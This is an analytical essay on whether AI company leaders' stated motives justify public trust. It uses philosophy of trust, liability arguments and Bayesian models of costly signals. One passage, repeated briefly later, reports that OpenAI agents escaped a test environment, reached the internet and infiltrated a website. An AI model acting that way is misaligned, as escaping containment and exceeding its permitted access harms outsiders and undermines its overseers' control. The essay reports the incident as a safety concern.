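# AI leaders' stated motives and whether to trust developers with transformative technology

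## Why the motives of AI leaders are a public question

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their leaders say the technology may cure diseases and multiply what one person can do, and several also say it could end in catastrophe. They build it anyway and give reasons for doing so. A stated motive is the reason a leader gives in public, which may or may not be their actual reason. Nobody outside the company needs to care about the motives behind most products, but the debate about AI has widened to include them. A columnist in The Brussels Times, writing after a critical New Yorker profile of one of these leaders, observed that people who used to ask whether they could trust the machines now have to look just as closely at those who own and control them.

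The subject of that profile was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In 2026 he gave two answers about trust. In April an interviewer asked why people should trust him to be at the forefront of a technology that he expected to change so much of their lives. According to the transcript of Axios' *OpenAI’s warning*, Altman replied that the people building AI had to be trustworthy and of high integrity, and that almost everybody in the industry felt the gravity of the work. But he did not think "we should have to trust a single person to get every decision right", and he wanted people to use the tools and work out what rules society wished to put around them.

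On 15 September, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, the head of OpenAI said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*. Outlook India's *'Right To Be Afraid'* gives the same words and credits them to the BBC. His reasons were that it was the right thing and that "we feel the magnitude of this". He also said that the world was right to be afraid of AI. He was very confident that OpenAI and the rest of the industry could do the work safely. If they could not keep safety well ahead of what the models can do, he said, they would "slow down or stop".

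These answers do not literally contradict each other, because someone can refuse to trust any single person and still trust an industry. Airline passengers do so every day, though mostly because licensing authorities and inspectors oversee the pilots. In April, Altman based the trust he hoped for on a similar safeguard, rules that society would choose. In September, according to MyJoyOnline, he thought AI companies could essentially regulate themselves, which based that trust on the companies' own wish to do right. Once a company offers its good intentions as a reason to let it govern itself, its motives become a public question, because the argument that the public will be safe depends on those intentions, and anyone the technology affects may ask whether they are as good as the company claims.

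### The technology and the race

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The same model can write software, draft a contract and help a biologist plan an experiment, so a decision about one product affects many fields at once. These models can also be used to cause harm. Altman, whose company, OpenAI, sells them, told Axios in April that he expected significant threats from cyberattacks within a year, and that terrorist groups using AI to create new pathogens would not remain a theoretical worry for long.

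The stated goal of much of this work is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Developers define it differently, and the differences have become awkward as the models improve. In the April interview, Altman said that OpenAI was close enough to AGI for the precise definition to matter, and that some people would say it had already arrived while others would say it had not. A leader who promises to behave in a certain way once AGI exists, and who also decides when to say that it exists, controls when the promise has to be kept. The same leaders now also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a practical matter.

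A race here means a competition in which each developer gains by being first and can go faster by spending less on safety. Suppose two companies finish training similar models in the same week, and one tests its model for three months before release while the other tests for one. The company that tests longer gives its rival two months of customers and revenue, even though both may have preferred that each test for three months. Even well-meaning companies can cut testing short if each doubts that the other will wait.

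On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", an essay credited to Altman, company president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises the essay as saying that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The essay says that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

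Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, sees the incentives differently. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote on the day of Altman's San Francisco appearance. Alignment is the work of making a model do what people intend. If he is right, safety work helps a lab keep up with its rivals, and the race is much less worrying. OpenAI's report of what it gave up by pausing is evidence against him, though the company has an interest in seeming to have made a sacrifice. Both may be right over different periods, since a careless developer could get ahead this quarter and lose its customers after an accident.

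In the Fortune column *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh describes the leaders as people who fear the race they are trying to win. In an August message to his staff, for example, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity's sake. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that Google had everything it needed to lead and that he firmly believed it would.

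### Five leaders and the reasons they give

Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that Altman, who still led OpenAI in December 2026, told a conference that month that its next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. In his latest statement of purpose, the November essay, he argues that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible, and that this aim is both the reason to keep building and the reason to limit how far superintelligence may surpass the people it serves. He concludes that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But VandeHei (2026), who condenses the journalist Kevin Roose's book on the AI leaders in *How to think about the AI gods*, concludes that Altman's purpose is "the mystery".

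Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Roose's reading, as VandeHei summarizes it, Amodei believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do. Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, drafted the letter that launched the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. The comparison is revealing because Szilard's good intentions helped start the project but did not give him control over how it ended. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development across the industry and for government regulation.

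Hassabis no longer runs a frontier developer from day to day, as *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 5 August. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. His aim is scientific, and he wrote in a staff message published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis) that he had worked towards AGI his whole life and had always believed that the first use of AI should be to improve human health.

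Elon Musk owns the social network X, and his company xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, makes the Grok assistant. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. He too applauded Amodei's September call.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg said he aimed to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. In September, he argued for leaving safety to developers because they face significant liability if their models cause harm and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. This argument relies on developers' self-interest, not on trust in his goodwill, so whether it holds depends on facts about courts and markets. At the same time, Altman appealed to conscience, which is much harder for an outsider to inspect.

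### What they decide for themselves

Motives would matter little if these leaders had no room to act on them. In practice they have a good deal.

Altman told Axios that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and then held it back for many months before releasing it in 2023. During that time, a relatively small number of people knew what it was and could not talk about it. They believed that the world would never be quite the same, and that the way they released the model would push events in a better direction, he hoped, "but possibly a worse direction". So a few employees of one company chose when and how to release a model whose release they considered historic, and by Altman's account they could not be sure of choosing well.

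The same few people also decide whom to tell about new models and how much to say. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, Altman spoke about models that OpenAI had not yet released. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him telling listeners to "Take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming soon. They could hardly check the claim themselves. A warning about an unreleased model may be a public service or an advertisement, and it sounds the same either way. Axios's journalists had made a similar point in April, acknowledging in Axios (2026) that Altman has every reason to play up the technology to raise money. They also disclosed that their company has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.

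Leaders also decide how a model behaves after its release. In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (Fortune, 2025), Altman said that philosophers and ethicists inform OpenAI's "model spec", its written code of behaviour for its models, but that he and the board make the final decision. He wanted the code to reflect a weighted average of humanity's moral views, not his own, and conceded that nobody could strike that balance perfectly. These choices affect an unusually large number of people. An OpenAI employee who works on ChatGPT's manner remarked to Altman that close to a billion people were talking to the same virtual brain, and Altman told Axios that no single person could ever speak to so many.

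AI leaders also decide when to stop. OpenAI paused in September and says it did so for safety. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, would leave all such decisions to developers. Speaking at Dreamforce on the same day as Altman, he said that no new laws were needed, that developers should decide what to release, and that a leader who feels the institution is not in control should "take a pause". Safety would then depend on leaders noticing trouble and being willing to pause even when that helps competitors. OpenAI's November essay proposes giving up some of this discretion through shared standards, under which a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before its models pass successive thresholds of capability. The measure it favours is perplexity, roughly how well a model predicts text. Until other developers accept the standards, however, OpenAI keeps its discretion.

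The motives that matter are therefore those of whoever makes the decision, who is not always the best-known leader. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of the Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Peers maintains in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had in effect been running the unit before the announcement. People who took comfort from Hassabis's love of science when judging when Google would release a model may already have been considering the wrong person's motives. Altman has described his own power in two ways. He told Carlson that he was the person to hold accountable, and he told Axios that he was "only one voice inside the company, obviously a big one". Both statements may be honest, but they leave it unclear how anyone outside OpenAI could hold him to account.

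### The replies to Altman

Critics immediately objected to Altman's request for trust, on different grounds. TVN24's *Szef giganta stawia sprawę jasno*, a Polish report, describes two of them at a conference in Washington. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's White House strategist, called the industry's leaders oligarchs and said nobody should ever believe what an oligarch says. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a handful of the world's richest men were making decisions that belonged to the people of the country. Proof of sincerity would weaken Bannon's complaint but not Sanders's, because the leaders would still be deciding for everyone else. Altman had raised a concern similar to Sanders's on 14 September, the day before he asked the world for its trust. In a post, he named the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly.

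People inside the industry had doubts as well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that leaving AI wholly unregulated meant "rolling dice with immense risks". Patrick Hillman, chief operating officer of the AI company Logical Intelligence, gave his impression that Silicon Valley might be the only institution Americans trusted less than Washington, and said both had earned that distrust. He wanted conduct rather than assurances from leaders who believe their work is dangerous, and asked them to "show us what you are prepared to stop doing".

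These exchanges raise three questions. Do a leader's motives matter to people outside the company, or is it enough to watch what the company does? If they matter, can outsiders discover them, given that an insincere leader could have made the same speech in San Francisco? And if the motives are good, does that make anyone safer while the race continues?

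## What it means to trust a developer, and when motives matter

Anyone who uses ChatGPT depends on OpenAI to some extent, and so do people who never use it but would suffer if an OpenAI model helped somebody build a weapon. Trusting a company is different from depending on it. The philosopher Annette Baier explained the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with the example of a neighbourhood shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there. They may rely on newly appointed guards to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. Relying on someone means counting on them to behave in a certain way, whatever their reasons. The customers trust the shopkeeper only if they also expect him to want them unharmed.

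The difference between relying on someone and trusting them shows when they don't do what was expected. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have accused him of letting them down. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, because they have left themselves open to harm in the belief that the other person bears them no ill will.

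Baier also describes trust as letting another person look after something one values, with some freedom to decide how. That freedom is useful because no patient can tell a surgeon in advance what to do about every surprise. But it also allows a surgeon who acts carelessly or maliciously to present the result as an honest judgement, keep the patient's trust and do more harm. AI developers have a great deal of this freedom, and an outsider who sees only a model's release can't easily tell a considered decision from a hurried one.

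Good will does not excuse someone for going beyond what they were entrusted to do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He means well, but he has still been untrustworthy as a babysitter. The same complaint could be made about a well-meaning developer that takes charge of humanity's future when its customers only wanted a writing assistant.

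Trust is an attitude toward someone you depend on, and that person is trustworthy if they have the competence and motives that would make trust correct. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, which is why Altman's appeal in San Francisco could not achieve much by itself. Baier observes that most adults cannot trust at will when someone says "Trust me!" They either trust the speaker already or properly ask what reason they have to. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. By that standard, the public needs a way to tell which AI companies deserve trust. A campaign that raised confidence in all of them would do harm if some did not deserve it, and refusing to believe a careful company would also be a mistake.

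### Zuckerberg's liability argument

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that trust could rest on self-interest. In his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, he says that I trust you when I think you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. In his phrase, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". A subscriber who can cancel at any time has some reason to trust an AI company in this sense.

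Zuckerberg relied on interests of this kind in a post on X on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports his view that competition and liability give each company reason enough to act on safety by itself. He argued that developers had a natural incentive to make their models more aligned, because people would not want agents that failed to do what they asked, and that liability for any harm gave them a second incentive. His example was Meta's own AI agent, Muse. Meta delayed it for several months to improve its safety and security, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. He wrote that Meta had not waited for anyone else to do the same because the delay was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", a reason that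 closely fits Hardin's idea of one party's interest including another's.

The incentive customers create fits Hardin's account well, but it protects only customers. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network also wants an agent that does what he asks. In July, OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had escaped from a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website. This harmed an outsider during a test, and customers' preference for obedient software could not have prevented it.

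Liability is supposed to protect such outsiders, but it does so by making the developer fear a penalty. The developer has no relationship with them to value. *Trust and Trustworthiness* does not extend the idea of trust to such cases, and neither did Hardin elsewhere. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* cites his point that trust does not apply when I am holding a gun to your head, although I can be quite sure that you will do as I tell you. A lawsuit is a much milder threat, but it is still a threat. So if Zuckerberg's argument works, it shows only that the public can rely on developers, to an extent that depends on the strength of the incentive.

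Liability deters a company only if the law covers the case, the victims can trace the damage to a particular model, and the company can pay. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he objects to the growing use of liability as an argument against regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that this argument presumes that legislators can pass new laws for AI or that someone can work out how the present ones apply. Marcus concludes that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. That may be too strong, since ordinary negligence law can already cover some harms, but the limit on what a company can pay is harder to overcome. It makes liability weakest for the disasters that AI leaders say they fear most. Suppose a release carries a 1 per cent chance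 of doing $10 trillion of damage, so that the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it has at most a tenth of the incentive it ought to have.

Meta's recent history both supports and weakens Zuckerberg's case. In August the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A sum that large is a real incentive for any board, but if the allegations are true, the prospect of such lawsuits did not stop the company. The allegations also point to a weakness in Hardin's account, because a company that makes its product addictive strongly values continuing its relationship with users.

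The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the same weakness with a sexist employer who treats his women employees reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He considers enough of their interests to make them stay but ignores the one they do not know he is violating. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Users of an AI product are in a similar position if the company neglects an interest of theirs in ways they cannot see.

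Baier wrote that a sensible person who concludes that only fear of sanctions keeps someone to their duties will reduce that person's discretion to virtually nothing, because discretion gives them cover for working against the sanctions themselves. Zuckerberg drew the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. He thinks that if developers behave because they fear liability, each can decide for itself how fast to go. This view is defensible, because a developer knows its own model better than any official does, and a law that punishes bad results leaves it free to find the cheapest way of avoiding them. But the argument holds only if the results come to light, the company still exists to pay for them, and it does not use its freedom to escape the threat, for instance by lobbying for immunity.

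Baier proposed a test that bears on this last worry. A trust relationship is unhealthy to the extent that one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. People usually keep their professional pride when they know others count on it, but fear often prompts them to look for a way out. She made exceptions for cases such as policing and ordinary crime, where some fear is appropriate. Corporate liability is probably another exception, provided that the companies do not write the law.

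### Commitments and companies

Katherine Hawley, also a philosopher, thought that trust differs from reliance because it involves commitment, not because of motives. She imagined a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, so I get to eat the leftovers. I rely on the colleague but have no right to complain on a day when nothing is left. In her second version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts it, we enjoy eating together, my colleague tells me about tomorrow's lunch, and I say how much I look forward to it. If the colleague then brings nothing, I can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, because the colleague has taken on something like a commitment. On this account, trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. A trustworthy person does what they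 are committed to doing, whatever their motive.

Judging an AI company by its commitments appeals to outsiders because they can compare what it does with what it promised, without having to judge its leaders' motives. The public could hold OpenAI to Altman's promise to slow down or stop if safety fell behind. Zuckerberg mostly offered a forecast about incentives. He came closest to a commitment when he said that every developer has a responsibility to move at the pace that safe training requires, but he left each developer to decide what that pace is.

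Keeping a commitment can also betray someone's trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Andrew Kirton involving an enlisted sailor who was in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed. A developer has commitments to investors and customers as well as to the public, and in an emergency the public may be trusting it to break some of them.

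A further question is whether a company is the kind of thing one can trust. Baier meant her analysis to cover firms and nations, but later said that it did not easily extend to organisations. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, suggested that with groups we may need only reliability. She argued that a company's public statement is a little like a reading from a complicated machine. If the reading is false, we can blame the people who designed and maintained the machine without supposing that the machine has betrayed us. On this view, trust and resentment properly apply to individuals, such as the executive who cut the testing short or the founder who set the company up to reward him for it.

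Hawley also noted that good individuals do not guarantee a reliable organisation. Everyone in a public relations agency or a lobbying group may be doing their job properly when the group misleads its audience, because that is the group's purpose. An AI company is not a lobbying group, but its chief executive's sincerity is still weaker evidence of how the company will act than it seems, because the company's actions also depend on what it rewards everyone else for doing.

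In *Trusting groups*, a reply to Hawley, Bennett (2023) defends trust in organisations with the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can take the company at its word about its environmental commitments, read the evidence it submitted to the regulator, or test the waste water herself, perhaps with neighbours who help pay for an expert. Bennett argues that taking the company at its word exposes her to a particular danger, because the company may have chosen its words to mislead. We need the idea of a trustworthy company to describe what would remove that danger.

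Someone worried about an AI model has the same three options. They can read the developer's safety statement, study its published test results or get an independent evaluator to examine the model. The third requires the least trust in the developer, and Zuckerberg favours it. He wrote that Meta already uses outside reviewers, and called for more, and more diverse, reviewers. But a resident can collect waste water without asking the factory, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release, unless a law provides otherwise. Until the release, most people have little choice but to take the company's word for much of what they want to know. So Hawley is right that reliability is what the public wants from a developer, but as Bennett rightly says, the public often has to trust someone to find out whether a developer is reliable.

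### Smith's butcher and two developers

Adam Smith gave the classic reason for ignoring motives. In *The Wealth of Nations* he wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. If competition makes a selfish butcher sell good meat, customers gain nothing by asking about his character.

Many dealings with AI companies are like this. A firm that buys a tool to sort its invoices can say what it wants, check a sample of the results, and change supplier next month if the tool is bad. Likewise, a butcher's customer can ask for a pound of beef, see it weighed, and know by the evening whether it was any good.

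The argument fails when these conditions are not met. Nobody can yet write down everything a powerful model must not do, so the developer has to fill the gaps in its instructions with its own judgement. Outsiders see little of how it tests a model or what it decides to overlook. Some mistakes are also permanent, since a company cannot recall a model once copies of it are public, and compensation cannot undo an epidemic. When others cannot specify, observe or reverse what a developer does, they depend on how it uses its discretion, which depends partly on its motives.

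Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each test every model for three months before release, at a cost of $100 million a month, and publish the results. Birch does so because it estimates that every month of testing saves it $300 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Alder has made the same calculation, but it also counts harm to people who will never sue it or buy anything from it. Inspecting their records would reveal no difference, because both developers have acted the same way.

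Then a rival prepares to release a stronger model, and each month of delay begins to cost $1 billion in lost sales. Birch stops testing because it no longer pays for itself, while Alder continues. Anyone who called motives irrelevant last year because both companies behaved impeccably would have been right about that year, but would now be in danger from Birch.

The example does not show that good will is enough. If each month of testing cost $20 billion, even Alder might give way or go bankrupt. Baier warned that whoever depends on another's good will is vulnerable to its limits, and her shopkeeper wants his customers unharmed at least so long as this does not get in the way of his profits. Good motives raise the amount of money a developer will give up before it starts to cut safety. A government can have the same effect on Birch through fines. If it fines developers $2 billion for every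 month of testing they skip, and catches them, Birch will behave exactly as Alder does. Motives therefore matter most where nobody outside the company penalises carelessness, or where the company could escape the penalty. *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?* recommends combining regulation and the threat of punishment with efforts to instil better values, in markets that do not encourage a race to the bottom.

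This also narrows the disagreement among the philosophers. For Hawley, Birch was trustworthy as long as it kept its commitments, whatever its reasons. Baier would have said that the public could only rely on Birch, not trust it. But anyone deciding whether to depend on Birch next year wants to know if it will keep its commitments when they become expensive, and its reasons for keeping them so far are among the best clues. So motives can be useful evidence even if they aren't part of what makes a developer trustworthy.

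### Good will and competence

So far Alder's only possible failing has been a lack of money, but it might also be bad at testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to trust people, we have to rely on them to be competent as well as willing, usually only in some particular matter. A leader who would rather close the company than hurt anyone may still fail to notice that a model has found a way out of its test environment. OpenAI's agents infiltrated a website in July, which is alarming whether or not OpenAI wanted this.

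Public argument about AI leaders tends to conflate trust in their will to act well with trust in their skill. Altman asked the world to trust his company to do the right thing, which is a matter of will, and was also confident that the industry could do the work safely, which is a matter of skill. Huang gave more weight to skill. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that drew on the BBC's report, he called safety an engineering challenge. But he would leave the decision to pause to each company's leader, and pausing against the company's commercial interest takes more than engineering skill.

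The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer that missed a flaw because its tests were poor needs better tests, not a kinder chief executive, while one that skipped good tests to save time needs stronger incentives or different leaders. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which happened because, as Baier pointed out, someone who acted maliciously can claim to have made an honest mistake. Critics can also mistake clumsiness for greed.

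Competence is also the harder of the two to vouch for in advance. A surgeon has a record of operations much like the next one, but nobody has a record of controlling systems more capable than any that exist. On the day of Altman's appeal, Amodei came close to admitting this when he urged companies to examine their own safety records before attacking a competitor's. He said "I'm sure we're not perfect" about his own company, which had not had such a high-profile incident.

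### How much confidence is enough

Nobody can be certain of either quality, so the practical question is how sure one has to be. The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. Call the gain G if the other party honours the trust, and the loss L if they betray it, and let p be the probability that they honour it. Trusting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If refusing leaves things as they were, it is worth nothing, and trust pays when

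p > L / (G + L).

If trusting a developer brings a gain of 1 when the trust is warranted and a loss of 9 when it isn't, one should be more than 90 per cent sure that it is warranted before trusting them. With a loss of 99, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Knowing that a leader is probably sincere therefore helps less as the possible disaster gets larger.

The need for competence makes the thresholds harder to meet, because p is the chance that the developer is both willing and able. If the two are independent and an observer is 95 per cent sure of each, p is about 0.90, which barely passes the lower threshold. To pass the higher one, the observer would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each. Few people could claim to know a close friend that well, let alone a chief executive they have seen only in interviews. Outside checks can reduce the loss as well as improve behaviour. If inspectors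 caught most problems early and cut L from 9 to 3, the threshold would fall to 75 per cent.

Coleman's simple case assumes that refusing to trust costs nothing. AI leaders often deny this, most commonly with the claim that a worse developer would otherwise lead. Suppose that refusal itself leads to an outcome worth B, which may be negative. Trust now pays when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than B, and the threshold becomes

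p > (L + B) / (G + L).

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Outcome of refusing (B) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | −5 | 40% |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 99 | −5 | 94% |

A bad alternative can greatly lower the threshold for trust. With a loss of 9 and a B of −5, it can make sense to trust a developer who is more likely than not to betray that trust. The same B makes little difference when the loss is 99, because its effect depends on how bad refusal would be compared with betrayal. If refusal would be just as bad as betrayal, the threshold falls to zero. Someone who really believes that doesn't need to ask whether a leader is honest, since any chance of honesty would be enough. When leaders cite both their own good character and the danger posed by their rivals as reasons to trust them, their character matters less the stronger the argument about rivals is.

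Two people can therefore agree entirely about Altman or Amodei and still disagree about whether to trust him. Say that both put p at 0.7, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. One thinks that nothing would be lost by refusing, so requires a p of at least 0.9 and refuses. The other puts B at −5, so requires only 0.4 and accepts. They may argue about his character even though they disagree only about what would happen without him.

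Much of the September dispute was about B in this sense. Trump warned that China would benefit if people cast doubt on AI's development, which makes refusal look as if it would have serious downsides. Amodei's remarks suggested they would be smaller. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei does not favour a complete halt, but said that even under a theoretical freeze companies would still be using perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the technology's possible value. If so, most of the benefit of existing models would still be available during a pause.

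B also depends on what form refusal takes. Stopping one American company might give the lead to another. A slowdown that applied to all of them would avoid this problem, and Amodei has asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could agree on a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, replied in general terms that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company benefits when the public believes that the alternatives to trusting it are terrible, and also benefits if it can help design those alternatives.

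## What a stated motive is worth as evidence

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Dario Amodei said again that he and his co-founders had started the company so that the most powerful technology of the time would benefit humankind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The company had just raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei may have meant every word, but an insincere chief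 executive in his position would have given much the same speech, so it is weak evidence of his motives.

### What leaders stand to gain

Money is the easiest incentive to measure, at least at Anthropic, which had to disclose its founders' holdings in its US IPO filing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of the seven held about 240 million shares. Amodei's 240.6 million were worth about $20 billion at the IPO price of $83. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion, about a tenth of the company.

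The share counts come from the company. Before the listing, newspapers discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion, which did not come from the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* attributes that valuation only to unnamed "media reports". According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, counting options and other shares not yet issued.

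If a reputation for care raises the share price by 10 per cent, Amodei's $20 billion holding gains about $2 billion. He cannot collect most of that quickly, because the founders have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year. According to The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*, all seven have also pledged 80 per cent of their holdings to philanthropic causes, but the pledges are not legally binding. If Amodei honours his, he keeps about $4 billion of the $20 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive without removing it, since someone who plans to give away $16 billion may still want more to give.

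Control may matter more than money to people who are already rich. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and they keep that power as long as at least three of them remain in the group. An independent trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors who bought shares in November cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so they depend on the founders' intentions and have good reason to want to hear about them.

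A public-spirited reputation also attracts staff. Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI when he told Robert Wiblin (2017), in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had joined because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety. He might not have joined a laboratory that seemed indifferent to safety.

Lawmakers are also more likely to listen to a company they think well of, which may then help write rules that suit it. Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), they would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it, and would let the government block both its release and its use inside the company. A leader whom the public regards as humanity's responsible guardian also gains a status that few other chief executives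 have, regardless of the share price.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that an insincere person could make equally well. It can still be informative. A friend who texts that she is waiting at the north gate has no reason to lie, because both people want to meet. Cheap talk loses its value as evidence when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true, as a chief executive does when he describes his mission to investors.

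A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for a sincere person but usually not for an insincere one. Suppose that looking careful is worth $2 billion to any developer, through customers, recruits and a higher share price, and that delaying a model costs $3 billion. A leader who cares only about the company will not delay, because the company would lose a net $1 billion. A leader who also values the extra safety at $2 billion will delay. An observer who sees the delay can then tell that the leader values safety for its own sake.

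A sacrifice has to cost more than an insincere leader would gain from it, and that gain grows with the company. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a reputation that adds 1 per cent to its value is worth $15 billion. Both leaders in the example would now accept a $3 billion delay, the insincere one purely as advertising, so the delay would no longer distinguish them. A sacrifice that would have been convincing from a small laboratory may therefore be weak evidence of a very large developer's motives.

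Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a stated motive should change our belief in a leader's sincerity. In a hypothetical group of 200 leaders, half are sincere, and 95 per cent of the sincere and 80 per cent of the insincere say their mission is to benefit humanity. That makes 95 sincere leaders and 80 insincere ones, so 95 of the 175 who say it are sincere. Hearing a leader say it should therefore raise a 50 per cent belief in that leader's sincerity to only about 54 per cent.

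Suppose 60 of 100 sincere leaders and 10 of 100 insincere ones would perform some expensive act. Of the 70 who perform it, 60 are sincere, so seeing a leader perform it should raise our belief that the leader is sincere to 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

| Belief in sincerity beforehand | After the speech | After the costly act | After the leader declines to act |
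|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 54% | 86% | 31% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% | 80% |

Two people whose initial beliefs differ widely may still disagree after seeing the same sacrifice, as the top and bottom rows show. In this example, declining to act is weaker evidence than acting, since 40 per cent of sincere leaders would also decline. Failing to make the speech would lower a 50 per cent belief in a leader's sincerity to 20 per cent, because only 5 sincere leaders and 20 insincere ones stay silent. This effect may explain why almost every leader states a mission.

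Repeating the speech adds very little evidence, because a leader who gave it insincerely once would do so again. Someone who mistakenly treated ten such speeches as independent would raise the belief to 85 per cent, almost as high as after the expensive act. The result for the expensive act also depends heavily on how many insincere leaders would perform it. If half would do so because it is good advertising, seeing it raises the belief to only 55 per cent.

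To judge whether a leader is sincere, we can look for things that an insincere leader would probably not have said or done. An insincere leader has less reason to speak before there is anything to gain, to say things that hurt the company, to give up something valuable, or to keep pretending in private, so each of these suggests a test.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI (2014) lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Anthropic was founded more than seven years later. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the discussion as the start of Amodei's concern that superintelligence might destroy humanity.

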